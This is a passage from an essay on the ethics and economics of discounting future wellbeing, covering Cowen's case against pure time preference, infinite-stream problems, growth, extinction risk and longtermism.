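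Conversations with acquaintances are weak evidence, and Shane Frederick's 2003 survey gave mixed results. When he asked people to compare a death from pollution next year with one a century later, 64 percent called them equally bad. But when he asked how many lives a programme would have to save a century from now to match 100 lives saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies an annual discount rate of about 1.2 percent. Lloyd reconciles the answers by arguing that two deaths can be equally bad even if we have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one.

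That distinction also exempts his view from Cowen's argument, which relies on consequentialism to turn a ranking of outcomes into a duty.

Lloyd's explanation of why closeness in time matters is less persuasive than the bunker example. The person inside the bunker and the residents who face death in five days can influence almost all the same future events, whereas people seventy years from now cannot affect the decades in between. Lloyd thinks this shared burden may create special obligations, as friendship does. But he does not define in general how much two people's spheres of influence overlap. Beings without moral duties also have no such sphere, so his explanation gives no reason to save nearer infants before later ones, even though the intuition should be just as strong in that case.

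Lloyd also rejects a constant rate. He argues that no distance in time could make it right to save one person today instead of a billion later, so the weight given to later lives must level off above zero. This makes priorities change predictably as time passes. Lloyd accepts such changes, since a man who knows he will one day remarry can also foresee that his strongest obligations will change. Mogensen accepts them too, because a society consists of different people at different times and need not be consistent in the way one person should be. If they are right, partiality can justify favouring the next few generations, but not the steady discounting in standard economic models.

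### Infinite futures

The remaining objection is mathematical. If humanity lasts forever, undiscounted wellbeing may add up to infinity, and in the 1960s the economists Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond showed that weighting all generations equally then conflicts with other plausible conditions. As Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) describe the result in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, no complete and transitive ranking of all infinite streams of wellbeing satisfies both a weak Pareto condition and continuity unless it gives less weight to the far future.

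Infinite totals alone are not the trouble. Two units of wellbeing in every period are clearly better than one, although both add up to infinity. The trouble comes from continuity, which requires streams that are close together to have nearby places in the ranking. Diamond measures the distance between two streams by the largest gap between them in any single period. Broome shows what follows with a series of streams:

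(1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0, …)
(1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, …)
(1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0, …)

Each stream contains one unit in total, so an impartial planner ranks them all equally, and above (1/2, 0, 0, 0, …). But as the unit is spread more thinly, the stream's largest gap from the all-zero stream approaches zero. Continuity then requires the later streams to rank close to the all-zero stream, and so below (1/2, 0, 0, 0, …).

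Broome blames the continuity condition, which Diamond does not defend. Diamond's measure ignores the fact that small gaps in every period can add up to a large difference. Diamond also considers another measure, but it has a positive discount rate built in. An impartial ranking is possible if the continuity condition is weakened, or if the ranking can leave some streams uncompared.

Infinity also causes a practical problem. Suppose a stock of resources yields √x units of wellbeing a year when people use up a fraction x of it each year. Using a hundredth each year gives 0.1 units a year for 100 years, or 10 in total. Using half as much gives about 0.07 units a year for 200 years, or about 14 in total. Slower use always gives a larger total, but never using the stock gives nothing, so an impartial planner has no best rate to choose. Broome regards this as a real difficulty in such a world,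 not as evidence against impartiality. People there might have to settle for a rate that is good enough.

In 2018, Chichilnisky and colleagues avoided both problems by weighting generations only for the risk of extinction. Expected total wellbeing is then finite if the chance of survival falls fast enough to keep the expected number of people who will ever live finite, and if there are limits to how good or bad a life can be. This works for the actual world, but Broome thinks an ethical theory should also handle a world that never ends.

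Even if the mathematical objection succeeded, it would support only a tiny discount rate, because any positive rate satisfies Diamond's condition. At 0.0001 percent a year, one unit of wellbeing every year forever adds up to about a million units, and wellbeing a thousand years from now keeps 99.9 percent of its weight. The British δ is 5,000 times that rate. A rate this small would still conflict with the Pareto principle, but in Sarah's case the conflict would arise only if her better life came more than about 95,000 years later.

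## From zero discounting to the weight of the far future

In later work Cowen asked what a government should do once it accepts a δ of zero. His paper *Policy Implications of Zero Discounting* (2004) examines what we owe politically to future generations, and whether markets or politics give more weight to the distant future. By 2007 he had concluded that governments should maximize sustainable economic growth, and he still holds that view. Longtermists, who regard improving the long-run future as a key moral priority of our time, also reject pure time preference. Many of them conclude that we should above all protect humanity from extinction, but neither this conclusion nor Cowen's follows from a zero rate alone.

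### Astronauts who return in a million years

The 2007 paper adds an example from relativity to the case against δ, which Cowen had posted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, a year earlier (*The economics of relativity*, 2006). A spacecraft leaves Earth at nearly the speed of light. Little time passes on board, so the crew can return millions of years from now, hardly older, if they have enough fuel to land. A planner who discounts by Earth's calendar would value their survival at practically nothing. Even if they came back after only 1,000 years, a δ of 1 percent would cut the value of saving them to about 1/21,000 of its undiscounted value. Cowen expects readers to want to pay for the fuel, then asks how the crew differ from everyone else who will be alive when they land.

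A discounter could reply that she measures time by the crew's own clocks. If the crew age ten years, a δ of 1 percent reduces the weight of their wellbeing by only about a tenth. But people born on Earth during the voyage have no such clock before their birth, so she would need another reason to discount their wellbeing for those years. She could also appeal to partiality, since we sent the crew and owe them a safe return but may owe less to the strangers they will meet.

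The example can also repair a weakness in the Pareto argument, although Cowen doesn't use it that way. The argument required Sarah to prefer one birth date to another before she existed, whereas an astronaut is alive and can choose. Suppose she can take either of two voyages that each last ten years by her own clock. One returns to Earth after a century and the other after a millennium, and her life would go slightly better after the millennium voyage. If her choice affects nobody else, the Pareto principle favours that voyage, but a planner who discounts by Earth's calendar overrules her.

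### The case for growth

Almost every policy makes somebody worse off, so a government has to weigh losses against gains. Cowen looks for cases in which the gains are so large that the method of weighing hardly matters. He thinks growth provides them, because life in a much richer society is better for virtually everyone. In an early online version of his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen argues that governments should increase what he calls "Wealth Plus", which includes leisure, unpaid work at home and the environment as well as measured output. The attachments in the title are to growth and to human rights, which limit what a government may do for the sake of growth.

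The argument relies on compounding. If two countries start equally rich and one grows a percentage point faster, the ratio of their incomes after *t* years is about 1.01ᵗ. The ratio reaches 3 after ln 3 / ln 1.01, or about 110, years. With a two-point advantage, it takes 55.5 years. A discount rate δ of 1 percent would give wellbeing 110 years from now a third of the weight of wellbeing today, so it would shrink the benefit by the same factor by which the faster growth had raised income.

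Removing δ leaves the other term in the Ramsey equation, ηg, which lowers the value of extra consumption for people who are already rich. Joshua Kim raised this point without the algebra in his response to *The Case for the Longer Term*, Cowen's summary of his book for the online magazine *Cato Unbound*. Kim asked why he should support policies that make his grandchildren even richer, when compounding growth will almost certainly make them much richer than he is.

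The answer depends heavily on η. Suppose a society could raise its growth rate from 2 to 3 percent for good by giving up a fixed share of its consumption every year. The standard formula, with a constant population, gives the largest share worth giving up:

| | δ = 1% | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 63% | any share short of everything |
| η = 2 | 25% | 33% |

If η is 1, the yearly gain from faster growth increases without limit and eventually outweighs any fixed sacrifice. If η is 2, extra income adds so little to the wellbeing of rich people that even an endless future of faster growth justifies giving up at most a third. Lowering δ from 1 percent to zero raises that limit only from a quarter to a third.

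Cowen would not accept this use of the formula. He replaces ηg with rough comparisons between whole lives, because he thinks the main benefits of growth are not small additions to the consumption of comfortable people. Someone about to die is poor in the sense that matters, whatever century she lives in, and a richer society is more likely to save her. He also values beauty, creativity and discovery apart from their effect on happiness. In the *Cato Unbound* essay he concedes that past a certain level of comfort a utilitarian has only "modest" reasons to want more wealth, while someone who accepts these other values has compelling reasons. His case for growth therefore depends at least as much on his view of what is valuable as on his discount rate.

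When δ is zero, it matters a great deal whether an effect lasts. Cowen treats the cost of moving coastal towns away from rising seas as a one-time loss that later growth can make up. He worries more about any effect of climate change that permanently slows growth. Economists disagree about which losses are permanent. An economy that loses capital recovers in the Solow growth model, but the loss compounds in models where growth feeds on itself. Cowen thinks even a modest chance that the second kind of model is right should make governments wary of one-time losses.

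None of this requires δ to be exactly zero. In 2007 Cowen proposed a looser postulate, that distance in time alone should never make a widespread tragedy insignificant. He also suggested preferring one course of history to another if its total wellbeing moves ahead at some date and stays ahead for long enough, perhaps fifty or two hundred years. But when the physicist Sean Carroll pressed him for a number in Mindscape's *Tyler Cowen on Maximizing Growth and Thinking for the Future*, he answered "Zero", with a separate allowance for risk.

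### What longtermists take from a zero rate

Longtermists begin with the size of the future. Tarsney, in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, notes that humanity could survive some 500 million years even if it lasted only until the brightening sun made Earth too hot for complex life. With a δ of 1 percent, 500 million years of constant wellbeing would count for about as much as 100 years at full weight. Such a rate would undermine almost any argument from the size of the future.

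The main longtermist texts reject pure time preference in somewhat different ways. Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), assumes that the value of a period of history does not depend on when it occurs. In an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord rejects pure time preference but accepts a discount for the chance that a catastrophe will prevent future benefits. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, also set pure time preference aside, and argue that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's most important decisions. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) makes a weaker claim. He compares distance in time to distance in space, but allows that we may give extra weight to people close to us and to those who have benefited us.

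This concession does little harm to MacAskill's argument. If everyone born after today counted for a tenth as much as we do, 500 million years of future lives would still have the weight of 50 million years at full value. Longtermists only need the weight of future people to stay above some fixed level. So their case is little weakened by the planner who escapes Cowen's argument by giving everyone now alive a weight of 1 and everyone else 0.37. A constant yearly discount would weaken it much more, and Cowen's argument counts directly against such a discount.

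Ramsey and Parfit had both rejected pure time preference before Cowen's chapter appeared, so this agreement doesn't show that longtermists got their premise from it. Cowen gives the chapter little attention in his later work. In the 2007 paper, he quotes his joint chapter with Parfit in the main text but mentions his own only in a footnote, as "attempting to axiomatize zero discounting". In the *Cato Unbound* essay, he presents *Stubborn Attachments* as working out the implications of Parfit's 1984 appendix on the social discount rate.

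Cowen admires effective altruism, the movement from which longtermism grew, but complains that it neglects economic growth. He has debated with people in the movement. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), a researcher from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours questioned him about the book, but that was five years after Beckstead's thesis.

### Extinction risk as a discount

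A planner with a δ of zero must still allow for extinction. If humanity has the same chance *p* of dying out every year, its expected survival time is about 1/*p* years, or 1,000 years if *p* is 0.1 percent and 100 years if *p* is 1 percent. A constant risk therefore reduces the expected value of the future about as much as a δ of the same size.

People can reduce a risk, though, and the value of doing so depends greatly on δ. Permanently halving a yearly risk of 0.1 percent doubles the expected future from 1,000 years to 2,000. To a planner who also applies a δ of 1 percent, the same reduction is worth only about four years, because it raises the weighted total from 91 to 95.

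Temporary protection is worth much less. Removing the risk for one year adds just one year to the expected future if the risk then returns, and removing it for a century adds a century. The benefit becomes astronomical only if the risk later falls close to zero and stays there. Suppose that happens after the next hundred years. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 9.5 percent chance of dying out before then, and removing that chance would save about 48 million expected years out of 500 million. Ord hopes for this kind of future and thinks humanity could reach lasting safety after the next century. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe during that century, meaning extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about one in six, and considers artificial intelligence the largest source of it.

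Cowen's growth argument depends on a much shorter period. He grants that if the world were about to end, we should feed the hungry and throw a party, but an extra point of growth triples income in 110 years. He cites a count of sixty past civilizations that lasted 403 years on average. If the chance of collapse were constant, a civilization with that life expectancy would have about a 76 percent chance of lasting 110 years.

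Growth and safety can also conflict. Another respondent in *Cato Unbound*, Eli Dourado, imagined an action with equal chances of tripling the world's wealth and destroying civilization, which raises expected wealth by half. Cowen replied that he puts special weight on extinction and does not want to maximize the expected value of civilization. He would refuse to play double or nothing with the galaxy even at odds of 51 to 49. A δ of zero determines how much later wellbeing counts, but not how much risk to accept.

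### Predicting distant effects

We must also be able to influence the far future in a direction we can foresee. The philosopher Agnes Callard, the third respondent, compared helping people in a thousand years to buying a present for a teenager one last met as a toddler. In her view, Cowen combines a duty to the distant future with near-total ignorance of it, and so recommends roughly the lives and institutions we already have. She also thought that his astronaut example read like a "half-joke" and that the argument really rested on the analogy between time and space.

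Cowen answered that his advice is not so conservative, since he wants governments to spend much less on the old and more on the young. He also answered that even if nobody can foresee the details of the future, people should invest in good institutions, which are likely to help in many possible futures.

Cowen discusses the problem at greater length in the online version of the book, using an example from the philosopher James Lenman. The Allied commanders must choose between two beaches for the D-Day landings and have no military reason to prefer either, but landing at one of them will break a dog's leg. Because the choice may change the rest of history, Lenman doubts that the dog's injury gives them more than an extremely weak reason to choose the other beach. Cowen is willing to grant this. He then replaces the dog with a hundred civilians, and thinks it obvious that the commanders should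 spare them even without knowing what else will follow. He concludes that large benefits remain good reasons to act under such uncertainty, even though small ones do not.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks uncertainty makes all consequences irrelevant. It gives less support for weighing effects in the far future, because the civilians would die at once, and even a planner with a very high δ would spare them. To justify a policy by its effects in a thousand years, Cowen or a longtermist needs some reason to expect those effects to last. If a change has a 1 percent chance of being undone each year, it can be expected to last about 100 years, however long humanity survives. Tarsney models interventions this way and finds that the longtermist case looks strong for anyone willing to maximize expected value, but that on some views about the world it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous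 benefits.

### Whether extra lives add value

Many arguments for preventing extinction count the good lives that extinction would prevent. The Pareto argument does not support counting these lives, because it compares outcomes that contain the same people. Someone who is never born because humanity dies out is not worse off, since she does not exist in that outcome.

In the standard formula for V, Cowen's argument concerns only the weight Δ(t). The decision to multiply by the number of people, N(t), needs a separate defence. Suppose that ten billion people live at a wellbeing of 100, and that humanity then either dies out painlessly or continues with ten billion more people at 80. Three rankings, all with a δ of zero, disagree:

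- Someone who adds up wellbeing prefers survival, by 1,800 billion to 1,000 billion.
- Someone who averages over everyone who ever lives prefers extinction, by 100 to 90.
- Someone who counts only gains and losses to people who exist in both outcomes is indifferent.

All three would give Sarah her better life, so her case doesn't help us choose between them. In his thesis, Beckstead assumes that dates don't matter and adds an explicit premise that a period containing good lives is better than an empty one. Greaves and MacAskill point out that some ways of improving the far future don't depend on adding lives. Their examples include influencing how advanced artificial intelligence develops, which could make life better or worse for people who will exist in any case.

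Cowen gives added lives some value. In *Stubborn Attachments* he considers whether governments should value a life at its replacement cost. This might be $10,000 in birth subsidies, compared with the $4 million that economists infer from what people pay to avoid risks. He rejects the lower figure but thinks a new life partly makes up for a lost one. Callard disagrees, arguing that one person cannot replace another, though she allows that it may be good for new people to come into existence. In the *Mindscape* interview Cowen favours policies that let societies support more people, but does not want to increase numbers "for their own sake".

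Future people's existence depends on our choices, which can also be used to argue for discounting. *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* (2024) lists this, along with equality and special duties, as a reason why moral concern should decline over time. But uncertainty about who will exist and doubt about the value of extra lives apply to next year's births as well as to those in a thousand years, so neither supports a yearly discount.

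### Arrow on excessive sacrifice

The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999), objected that a δ of zero demands too much of people alive now. Suppose capital earns the same return *r* however much of it there is. By the Ramsey equation, consumption should grow at a rate of (r − δ)/η. To grow that fast, the economy must save the following share of its income:

s = (1 − δ/r) / η

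With a δ of zero and an η of 1.5, the share is two thirds. Most countries save less than half of that.

Discounting is a clumsy way to avoid this result. If the return is 5 percent, a δ of 1 percent lowers the required saving only to 53 percent of income. Lowering it to 20 percent takes a δ of 3.5 percent, which gives wellbeing a century from now about a thirtieth of its present weight. The figure of two thirds also depends on the assumption of a constant return. In a Solow model, where each addition to capital earns less than the last, typical figures give a saving rate of about 29 percent with a δ of zero and 26 percent with a δ of 1 percent. (These assume that capital receives a third of income and wears out at 5 percent a year, and that consumption grows at 2 percent.)

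Arrow accepted that treating generations alike is a reasonable moral requirement, but he thought people may also give weight to their own interests. Parfit had already replied to the argument from sacrifice, and he and Cowen repeated the reply in their joint chapter. They argued that if morality cannot demand more than a certain sacrifice from one generation, planners should limit the sacrifice directly. A discount rate would also reduce planners' concern about grave harms to later people that the present generation could prevent with little sacrifice.

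This reply separates how good an outcome is from what people must do to bring it about. It suits the joint chapter better than Cowen's own, which assumes consequentialism. A consequentialist who thinks people ought always to do what is best must accept whatever saving rate the calculation yields. Cowen no longer holds that view, and half-jokingly describes himself as a "two-thirds utilitarian". In *Cato Unbound* he adds that our obligation to save is much weaker as long as the returns on investment stay low. But in Arrow's formula *r* drops out when δ is zero, so a low return reduces the required saving only if further saving would lower the return further.
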